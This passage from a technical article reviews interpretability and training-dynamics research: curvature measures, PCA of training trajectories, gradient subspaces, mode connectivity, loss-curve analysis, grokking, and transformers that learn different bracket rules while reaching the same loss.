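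They then compared each component's geometry with its effect on the model. In the finished model, switching off components with higher LLC estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. During training, changes in a component's average curvature and changes in its effect had a median correlation of 0.51. However, replacing each component's effect with the median effect across the model gave almost the same figure, 0.50, so most of the correlation during training came from a trend shared by the whole model.

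A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure, was more specific to each component. But it hardly tracked the components' growing importance in the circuit, with a correlation of 0.09. The researchers think these components became more important by having a stronger effect along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

Curvature also may not reflect the combined importance of components that do the same job. Eight attention heads in the first layer could largely replace one another, so switching off all eight did far more damage than the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone. Changes in the heads' combined curvature tracked that sum (0.71) but not the damage from switching off all eight (0.03).

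The study also split the estimate into the part due to curvature and the remainder. At the setting where the researchers compared the two, the remainder was typically about 0.03% of the estimate wherever the model's predictions stayed intact. Directions in which the loss grows like x⁴, which distinguish the LLC from the Hessian in theory, contributed almost nothing there.

Geometry and function also agreed much less on natural text containing brackets, where their correlation in the finished model fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text, so the model may use other components there. Anyone applying these measurements to a new task would also lack a known circuit to check them against.

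## Following the path of training, and the paths between trained models

The checkpoints from a training run record the route a network took across the landscape. Researchers plot this route to look for patterns in how training proceeds. They also measure the loss along paths between trained models to find out whether two models solve a task in the same way.

### Drawing the trajectory

Random directions capture almost none of a trajectory's motion. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead chooses the directions to suit the path:

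1. Take n checkpoints and subtract their average from each.
2. Find the direction along which the checkpoints vary most. This is the first principal component. The second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.
3. Plot each checkpoint's position along the first two components, in order of time.

Principal component analysis of n checkpoints needs only the n by n table of dot products between them, so it is feasible even for a large model. The resulting path usually looks orderly, with a smooth arc and most of the variance in the first two components.

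A random walk gives nearly the same picture. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that in a long random walk in many dimensions, the kth principal component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 76% for the first two together.

Each position in the walk is the sum of all the steps so far. Random steps in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two positions depends only on the steps they share. Positions 300 and 700, for example, share the first 300 steps. The table of dot products is therefore practically the same for every walk, and so is the plot.

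The formula comes from splitting the sequence of steps into waves, from slow to fast. In random steps, all the waves are equally strong on average. Adding up the steps to get positions weakens the fast waves, because their ups and downs soon cancel. The amplitude of the k-th wave is then proportional to 1/k, so its variance is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the k-th wave's share of the total variance is 6/(π²k²).

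The position along component k is a cosine with k half-periods. The first component moves from one end to the other, while the second goes there and back. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, which combine two vibrations at right angles. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

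Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. Its path in the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk. The variances also matched those of a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share, particularly at the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift would produce the same pattern.

In a random walk of 1,500 steps, a constant drift per step of less than 4% of the random step's length doubles the variance. It raises the first component's share of that variance from 61% to about 80%.

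A smooth path in two dimensions is therefore not evidence of structure by itself. Anyone who plots one should also plot a control, a random walk with the same number of checkpoints and the same distances between them. This doesn't require simulating a billion weights, because the dot product of two positions in the control is the sum of the squared lengths of the steps they share. Only features that the control lacks, such as a larger first component or a sharp turn, need an explanation.

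Even then, PCA shows some directions better than others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed noisy walks in a bowl, where the walk soon stops spreading along steep directions but keeps spreading for much longer along flat ones. The flattest directions therefore dominate the plot, which can hide an important change along a steep direction.

### Steep directions and useful directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained image classifiers and computed the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, taking as many as there were classes. For one network that recognises the ten handwritten digits, that meant ten directions out of about 90,000. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient's squared length lay in the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors. This subspace changed little over long periods, while the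 next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may take place mostly within the subspace.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this suggestion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches of data.) They trained small networks on images and film reviews until the gradient lay almost entirely in the top directions. When they then kept only the part of each update in those directions, the loss stopped falling. When they instead kept only the small remainder, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. One network had reached only 53% training accuracy at the switch, so the effect isn't confined to the end of training.

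Their two-weight example explains how the gradient can point mostly in a useless direction. Let the loss be

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

with the model at (0, 1), on the floor of a steep valley. The floor slopes down towards y = 0. The two possible batches have gradients of (100, 1) and (−100, 1) at this point, so a step with a learning rate of 0.0001 moves x to −0.01 or 0.01. At (0.01, 1) the gradient of the full loss is (10, 1), and 99% of its squared length is along x. Yet moving x back to zero would lower the loss by only 0.05, while moving y to zero would lower it by 0.5.

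Batch noise keeps pushing the model up the valley walls, so the gradient mostly points back down them. Consistent with this explanation, the gradient stopped aligning with the top directions as soon as Song and colleagues switched to the full dataset, and aligned with them again when they switched back to batches. With large learning rates, overshooting can have the same effect even without batch noise.

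Later experiments support the result but limit its use. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the updates in the top directions hardly changed the speed of training, while scaling the other updates changed it a lot. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training without updates in the top directions from the start often diverges at larger learning rates. Those updates may make little progress, but they help keep the model in the valley.

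None of this rules out that training needs only a few directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how strongly the final weights depend on the initial ones, and found that about 300 of them were enough to train a small network effectively. The mistake was to identify the useful directions with the steepest ones. (Readers who compare these papers should check what "bulk" means in each. For Song and colleagues it is everything outside the top directions, and training works there. The Jacobian paper uses the word for a different set, in which training fails.)

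### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose a similar picture for language models, in which a river runs slowly downhill between steep slopes. Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. For the loss ½γx² − y, with a large γ, the river is the line x = 0, and the loss falls along it as y increases.

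A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the river but also makes it bounce higher up the slopes. Under the theory's assumptions, both the speed and the extra loss from bouncing are proportional to the learning rate. This would explain why the loss stays relatively high while developers hold the learning rate constant for most of training, then drops sharply when they lower it quickly at the end and the model settles towards the river.

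Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and measured the loss on the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the two checkpoints lie on opposite slopes of a valley. In a second run, they lowered the learning rate after 20 billion tokens. This time the loss fell smoothly along the line from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

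These curves fit the picture, but they are better evidence for the slopes than for the river. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a noisy walk in a high-dimensional bowl wanders at a fixed distance from the bottom instead of settling there. Two checkpoints far apart in time lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the bottom, so the point halfway between them has only half the excess loss. A bowl without a river would therefore also produce the dip. The final loss is better evidence for a river, because it is often lower after a long phase at a constant learning rate than with a schedule that lowers the rate gradually.

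Wen and colleagues also suggest that the flat direction along the river corresponds to predictable tokens and the steep slopes to uncertain ones. In their toy language, a city's name precedes the name of one of its residents. For each city, the curvatures at the best solution sum to 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. The sum is 0.5 if half the residents have one name and half another, but only about 0.02 if 99% share a name. If real text behaves the same way, a model would learn facts along the river, and the final drop in the learning rate would improve the probabilities it assigns to tokens that are hard to predict. The proof covers only the toy language, modeled with a separate weight for every pair of city and name.

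### Lines and curves between models

The simplest path runs straight from a network's initial weights to its final ones. Goodfellow and others plotted the loss along this line in 2014 and, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recount, found that it often fell along the line's whole length. Training usually takes a different route. In the three-point landscape, the loss falls steadily on the line from (0, 0) to the bottom, yet the first step of gradient descent moved w₂ the wrong way. If the loss falls all along the line, an easy route existed, but that is no evidence about the obstacles training met or what the network learned.

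For two finished models θ_A and θ_B, the usual measure is the barrier, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines in terms of the loss along the straight line between them:

barrier = max over α of { L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)] }

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is about zero, the models have linear mode connectivity ("mode" means a low-loss solution).

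Even two models that compute the same function can have a high loss barrier between them. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

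Curved paths avoid most barriers. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), earlier studies on small datasets joined nearly arbitrary pairs of independently trained networks by curves of low error. One common kind of curve is

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_C + t²θ_B

where researchers train θ_C, a third full set of weights, to keep the loss low along the way. With as many adjustable numbers as the model itself, it's not surprising that they usually succeed.

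A low-loss path between two models is not evidence that they work alike. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) derives from earlier theory that in a sufficiently large network, such a path exists even between solutions that rely on completely different features of the input. For example, spare neurons can first form the second mechanism without connecting it to the output, and then the outgoing weights can gradually shift from the first mechanism to the second. The loss stays low during this shift because both mechanisms fit the data, and so does every mixture of their outputs.

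A low-loss straight line between two models is a stricter test, but the result depends heavily on how the models are related. In one standard experiment, researchers train a network for a while, copy it, and finish training the two copies on the same data in different orders. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated this with image classifiers and confirmed that a low-loss straight line connects the copies if the split comes late enough, which can still be early in training. For the same reason, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, models fine-tuned from one checkpoint connect much more readily than models trained separately. A low-loss line between two fine-tuned models may therefore reflect only their common origin.

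### Straight lines as a sign of shared strategy

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, removed this confound by comparing 100 models that started from the same BERT checkpoint. Each was trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer.

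For each pair of models, the researchers measured the loss on 512 ordinary test examples at every tenth of the straight line between them. They took the largest barrier on any stretch of the line as the distance between the two models. They then grouped the models by these distances, which gave clusters of 88 and 12.

The two clusters made different mistakes. Their average accuracy was 84.4% and 83.9% on ordinary examples. The larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6% on trick questions in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". The smaller cluster did better on another kind of trick question, in which the second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first, as in "If the dog barked, the cat ran" and "The dog barked". The models in the smaller cluster seem to have compared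 sets of words, while those in the larger one took account of grammar.

This result is impressive because the barriers were measured on ordinary examples but predicted behaviour on unusual ones. Sharpness was a much poorer predictor in the same models. But the larger cluster had hardly learned to reason about sentences either, since guessing would have scored 50% on the trick questions. Plain distance between the weights also separated the models well, so the barrier may not be what matters most.

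The pattern was less clear elsewhere. When models were trained to recognise duplicate questions, the clusters differed more in ordinary performance than on the trick questions, relative to the spread within the larger cluster. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer initial training, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. So barriers of a given size can separate strategies in one family of models but not in another.

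Lubana and colleagues deliberately gave networks a shortcut to learn by adding a small box to photographs from a standard ten-class dataset, in a position that gave away the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it used the picture. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but the loss didn't stay low along straight paths between them, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match.

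They also tried to remove the habit by fine-tuning on pictures without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the network usually stayed connected to its old self by a straight line and kept using the box. A large learning rate produced both a barrier and a change of strategy. They then designed a training method that deliberately creates a barrier and also pushes the network's activations to be similar with and without the box. For networks that had originally seen the box in 60% of their training pictures, the accuracy afterwards was:

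| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box unchanged, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so 10% is chance level. Judging by the first row alone, ordinary fine-tuning would seem to have worked slightly better. Both parts of the method contributed, so the experiment doesn't show that the barrier alone produced the result.

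Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models still have a barrier between them after correction for symmetries, they must rely on different features. They prove this only for a simple network with one hidden layer. The conjecture is hard to refute in practice, because anyone who finds an apparent counterexample may have missed a symmetry.

Two models can have no barrier between them and still work differently, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. For example, when the linear model's input z is always zero in the data, there is no barrier between its versions with w₃ = 0 and w₃ = 100, although they behave differently when z is not zero. If there is no barrier between a model's versions before and after fine-tuning meant to remove a habit, that is a reason to test for the habit, but it doesn't prove that the habit remains.

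Connection is therefore most useful for sorting many similar models before testing them. Juneja and colleagues needed 114 hours of GPU time to compare their 100 models pair by pair, and running each model once on the trick questions would have taken much less. The pairwise comparison has the advantage that researchers don't need to know in advance which strategies to look for. But it only suggests that two groups differ, and Juneja and colleagues needed the trick questions to find out how they differed.

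### Connecting large language models

Until recently, separately trained language models could seem disconnected only because their weights were poorly aligned. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still describes shared early training or alignment as the usual condition for a straight low-loss path. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, greatly improved the alignment. They first match the two models' attention heads and neurons, then use gradient descent to find rotations and other coordinate changes that lower the loss on the line between the models without changing either model's outputs. Their method transforms both models, whereas earlier methods transformed only one.

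On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the barrier almost vanished for language models with 160 million weights, and only small barriers remained for models with billions of weights. A barrier that an older method failed to remove is therefore poor evidence that two language models work differently.

A vanishing barrier isn't strong evidence that two models work alike, either, because the method adjusts millions of numbers in the changes of coordinates to lower the barrier. Before using the method to test whether models share a strategy, one would have to apply it to pairs of language models with planted differences, like the networks with and without the box, and check whether their barriers remain after an alignment that removes the barriers between models with the same strategy.

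## Reading a loss curve

A loss curve plots the loss against training time. Recording it takes almost no extra computation, because training computes the loss anyway, and it is often the only record of training that a developer publishes. Each point averages the loss over many tokens, so a model can gain or lose an ability without any visible change in the curve.

### What the number measures

Suppose that in some context the next token is x with true frequency p(x), and the model gives it the probability q(x). The average loss in that context is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

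−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that no model can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) call these the irreducible and the reducible loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*.

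If "yes" and "no" follow a context equally often, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.916 nats. Of this, 0.693 nats is entropy, the lowest average loss any model could reach, and the remaining 0.223 is the gap between the model and that limit. If only one continuation ever follows another context, and the model gives it a probability of 0.4, the loss is again 0.916 nats, but the entropy is zero and the gap is the whole loss. A model's losses on code and on poetry therefore don't show which of the two it predicts closer to the limit.

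Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and four characters per token (0.50 nats per character) predicts text worse than one with 2.5 nats per token and 5.5 characters per token (0.45 nats per character).

Henighan and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable loss by training models of many sizes and fitting a constant plus a term that shrinks with size. This worked for images, but for language they could not get a meaningful estimate even from the largest models of 2020, so their language formula has no constant. It gives the loss of a model with N weights as (N/(1.47×10¹⁴))^−0.070, which is 2.30 nats for a billion weights and 1.96 for ten billion. It also predicts a loss of zero for an infinitely large model, which is impossible if the text is at all unpredictable.

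A small gap in loss can still matter. When the researchers fine-tuned their image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving steadily with model size, even where the loss from their original training had almost levelled off.

### Rare behaviour disappears in the average

Suppose a model misbehaves on one token in ten million, and its loss on each of those tokens is 5 nats higher than it should be. The average loss rises by 5×10⁻⁷ nats. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens are independent, the standard error of the average over a test set of 50 million tokens is 3/√(5×10⁷), or about 4×10⁻⁴ nats, which is 850 times the rise. Shrinking the error to the size of the rise would take 36 trillion tokens, nine times as many as OLMo-2 7B saw in pre-training.

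Comparing two models on the same tokens reduces the noise, because a token that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of only 0.3 nats per token, the standard error falls to 4×10⁻⁵, which is still 85 times the effect. Even if the two models agreed everywhere else, only about five of the 50 million tokens would test the behaviour, and one in eight test sets of this size would contain two or fewer such tokens.

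A thousand tokens chosen because they call for the behaviour would reveal it far better. With the same standard deviation of 3 nats, their average loss has a standard error of 0.09 nats, so a difference of 5 nats is obvious. But someone has to suspect the behaviour first to know which tokens to choose.

### Sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

Suppose the tokens of a test set fall into four equal groups, each of which requires a different skill. The model learns the skills around steps τ = 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and the loss on each group at step t is 1/(1 + (t/τ)⁴) nats:

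| Step | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skill B | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skill C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Skill D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The loss on each group drops by 0.88 nats within two doublings of training time, but the average loss declines by only about a quarter of a nat per doubling through the middle of training.

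Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use the same idea to explain why loss falls so regularly as models grow. If the kth most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α), and models learn common skills first, then the loss that remains after a model has learned n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α, a smooth power law. They found tentative evidence that skill frequencies in language models roughly follow this pattern. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) supports the idea with experiments on synthetic data, where the average loss curve depended mainly on when the model learned each token and much less on the shape of each token's drop in loss.

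A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether a model learned gradually or in hidden steps, because both can produce a smooth curve.

A single drop in the loss can also contain more than one event. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a steep fall in BERT's loss between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000 of training. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words. Then, while the loss was still falling, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Penalising the attention pattern throughout training prevented this improvement, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on the pattern.

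To date such events, the researchers look for the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ a fixed number of steps. This is where the curve bends upward most sharply. For a rising score, that is the start of the rise. For a falling loss it is the end of the fall, so anyone who wants the start has to reverse the sign.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

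Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, search for hidden steps without deciding in advance which skills to look for. Splitting the loss by token is not enough for this, because one token can require several skills. In 347 + 285, getting the tens digit right means adding 4 and 8 and also carrying a 1 from the units. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore splits the loss by direction in the space of weights as well:

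1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction of greatest curvature that is perpendicular to all those already chosen, and add it to the list.
2. For each example x, each direction b and each pair of consecutive checkpoints, multiply the slope of the example's loss along b by the distance the weights moved along b. Add a small correction for curvature.
3. Sum these changes over time, which gives every example one loss curve per direction.
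4. Drop the directions along which the average loss rises over training, since they mostly reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, drop the examples whose loss rises.
5. Cluster the remaining curves, one direction at a time, so that examples whose loss falls at the same time end up together.

For example, if a token's loss has a slope of −2 nats per unit along b and the weights move by 0.01 along b, step 2 attributes a change of −0.02 nats to b.

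The researchers tested this on a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 digits of its answers along 50 directions and checked whether any cluster consisted of digits that require a carry. They also counted the clusters with a break after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off:

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late break |
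|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

Clustering the tokens by their plain loss curves separated them by position in the answer but not by carrying. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place 45% of the time and the hundreds place 49.5% of the time, so a cluster with 51% carries is close to what clustering that ignored carries would produce. Carrying became visible only after the loss was split by direction.

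Random directions did nearly as well as steep ones at this, so most of the gain came from splitting by direction, whether or not the directions were steep. The steep directions mattered more for finding late breaks. Those figures need some caution, because Kangaslahti and colleagues use the BERT study's formula, which as printed marks where a falling loss levels off, so some of the late drops may have started before step 1,000.

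The comparison is also somewhat biased towards POLCA. Its 97% is the best result from up to 50 clusterings, while the plain loss was clustered only once, and the researchers tuned the clustering settings on this task, where they knew the answer. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows which skills that model learned separately. Larger models would be harder to study this way, because the method needs frequent checkpoints and many Hessian computations.

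### When the loss on new data stays flat

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a small network can fit its training examples, perform at chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalise perfectly. Until then, neither the training loss nor the loss on new data shows that the improvement is coming.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens in a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but needed about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get the other pairs right.

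The trained network turns the inputs a and b into angles and adds them. It then gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest for the correct answer. A single frequency k can barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 and a full turn is 113. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network combines five frequencies, and removing any one of them from its outputs raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%.

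The researchers then used these frequencies to compute two more losses at earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the outputs, so this loss falls as the rule develops. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and used the training pairs, so this loss rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| | Epochs 0–1,400 | Epochs 1,400–9,400 | Epochs 9,400–14,000 |
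|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

So the rule formed over thousands of epochs while the ordinary curves were flat. A network can contain a working rule and still fail on new pairs if remnants of memorisation add larger errors to the scores. Weight decay eventually removes these remnants, and then the test loss drops. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also concludes that weight decay prunes the frequencies the network doesn't need.

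This is excellent evidence about what happened but little help in predicting it, because calculating the restricted loss requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They say they cannot tell in advance when the drop will come.

The useful measure also differs from task to task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that measuring how few frequencies dominate works well for modular addition, but that multiplication needs a different measure. The total size of the weights fell before the test loss did in Nanda's network, but according to *ILDR* (2026) it usually changes only during or after the transition. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found that, for modular addition, estimates of the local learning coefficient also follow the onset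 of generalisation.

On another task, the restricted loss gave almost no early warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two numbers have the same parity. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did, after a plateau of several thousand epochs.

Researchers found an earlier sign of generalisation by changing the weight decay during training. From many points on the plateau, they raised or lowered it for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when the network generalised. Early on, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Later, more weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner, and less delayed it. In one run, this pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. But each trial had to continue until the network generalised,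 so this is not a forecast either.

Whether large language models grok is less clear. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights, and report that benchmark accuracy jumps long after the loss on related training text has levelled off. But they grouped the benchmark questions by the step at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so accuracy within each group has to jump at about that step, even if the model improves gradually overall. The delay between the loss levelling off and the jump is more informative than the jump itself, but it depends on how the researchers matched training texts to questions.

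### Changes in activations while the loss falls

Researchers can also follow a model's activations through training without knowing any mechanism. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Li, Agrawal and colleagues presented such a study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 texts through the model and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token. They then measured how the variation among these activations spreads over different directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the ith principal direction, the effective rank is

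RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give a value of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the loss fell almost without interruption, while the effective rank collapsed during the learning-rate warm-up, grew by a factor of two or three, and then shrank again. In the Pythia models, the growth coincided with a closer match between the model's predictions and the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in the final phase, as the rank shrank again. Scores on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose during both the growth phase and the final phase.

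The sequence can vary. OLMo-2 7B, for example, showed signs of further growth and shrinkage late in training. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational, so a falling rank does not show that a model is acquiring facts.

Effective rank is also a poor guide to which directions matter. Removing the highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B's activations hardly affected its SciQ accuracy, but keeping only the top ten cut it from 84% to 23%. The model evidently relies on many directions that contribute little to the total variance.

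### Getting more out of a curve

The most useful improvement is to plot separate curves for different kinds of data. If code makes up 10% of the test tokens and its loss rises by 0.05 nats while the loss on everything else falls by 0.01, the average falls by 0.004 and the model seems to have improved. Saving the loss of every token in a fixed test set lets researchers regroup the tokens later to check for problems nobody anticipated during training.

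Checkpoints allow new measurements as well as new groupings. Nanda and colleagues could compute the restricted loss only after they had understood the final network, so they needed to have kept the early weights. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a billion-weight model takes 2 gigabytes, so a thousand fit on a 2-terabyte drive. Repeating experiments like those of Lin and Wang also requires the optimiser's running averages and the position in the training data.

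With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, as in the OLMoE study, a sudden change looks the same as one that took a tenth of the training run. Smoothing a curve over many steps also obscures how quickly a change happened. The choice of scale can create or hide a jump, so it helps to check a sudden gain in accuracy against a continuous measure such as the probability of the right answer. The changes in BERT were still abrupt on a continuous measure.

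Error bars should reflect how the test data were collected. Tokens from one document share a subject and a style, so treating them as independent understates the error. If 50 million tokens came from 50,000 documents and the losses within each document were perfectly correlated, the standard error in the earlier example would be 0.013 nats instead of 0.0004. The true value lies between the two, and one can estimate it by drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, recomputing the average, and repeating this many times.

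These error bars cover the choice of test text but not the randomness of training. To measure that, researchers have to train several models from different random seeds. In three runs of BERT, the grammatical attention pattern appeared within the same brief window, but its stability afterwards varied. A curve from a single run would have shown the timing correctly but misled readers about the pattern's stability.

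## Comparing models that have the same loss

Training several models from different random seeds also shows whether models that fit the data equally well have learned the same thing. Models with equal loss can differ in principle, and experiments can measure how much trained models actually differ.

### Two rules for the same brackets

The clearest case comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The researchers left out every string on which the rules disagree:

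| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| `(()(` | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | No |
| `))((` | Accept | Reject | No |

Counting brackets and checking their nesting give different answers on many strings, unless someone removes those strings from the data. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 brackets, 16,796 are correctly nested, and ten times as many have equal counts without correct nesting. A model that only counts would be wrong on 16% of random strings of this length, and its loss would be visibly higher. The loss can't separate the two rules in this experiment because the data contain no strings on which they disagree.

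All 270 models got at least 99% of new strings right when these were of the same kinds as the training strings. Their answers to 1,000 disputed strings varied widely:

| Layers | Models | Accept every disputed string (counting) | Judge by the first bracket | Reject at least 90% (close to nesting) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

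Li and colleagues describe the models as clustering around systematic rules. That fits the one-layer models well, but by the strict limits in the table, 147 of the 180 deeper models follow neither rule consistently. Most two-layer models lean towards nesting but do not quite meet the limit for it. There may therefore be no clear answer to which rule a model has learned.

The 18 models that judge by the first bracket accept `())(` and reject `))((`. They can't be using this rule on familiar strings, where it would be right only 75% of the time. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from early training. All 18 models trained without weight decay, which might have removed it, and many other one-layer models seem to have behaved the same way for part of their training. A model's behaviour on familiar data therefore may not reveal the rule it uses on other data.

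Depth and weight decay had the most influence on the outcome, but chance mattered too. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting and two-layer models towards nesting, so the claim that training favours the simpler rule is useful only if one knows which rule is simpler for a particular architecture.

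### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule without using the disputed strings. In `())(`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones by the third position, which breaks the nesting rule. The researchers looked for attention heads that separate such positions from the rest. When the model reaches the end of the string, such a head gives every position in one group more attention than any position in the other. A head counted if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both kinds of position.

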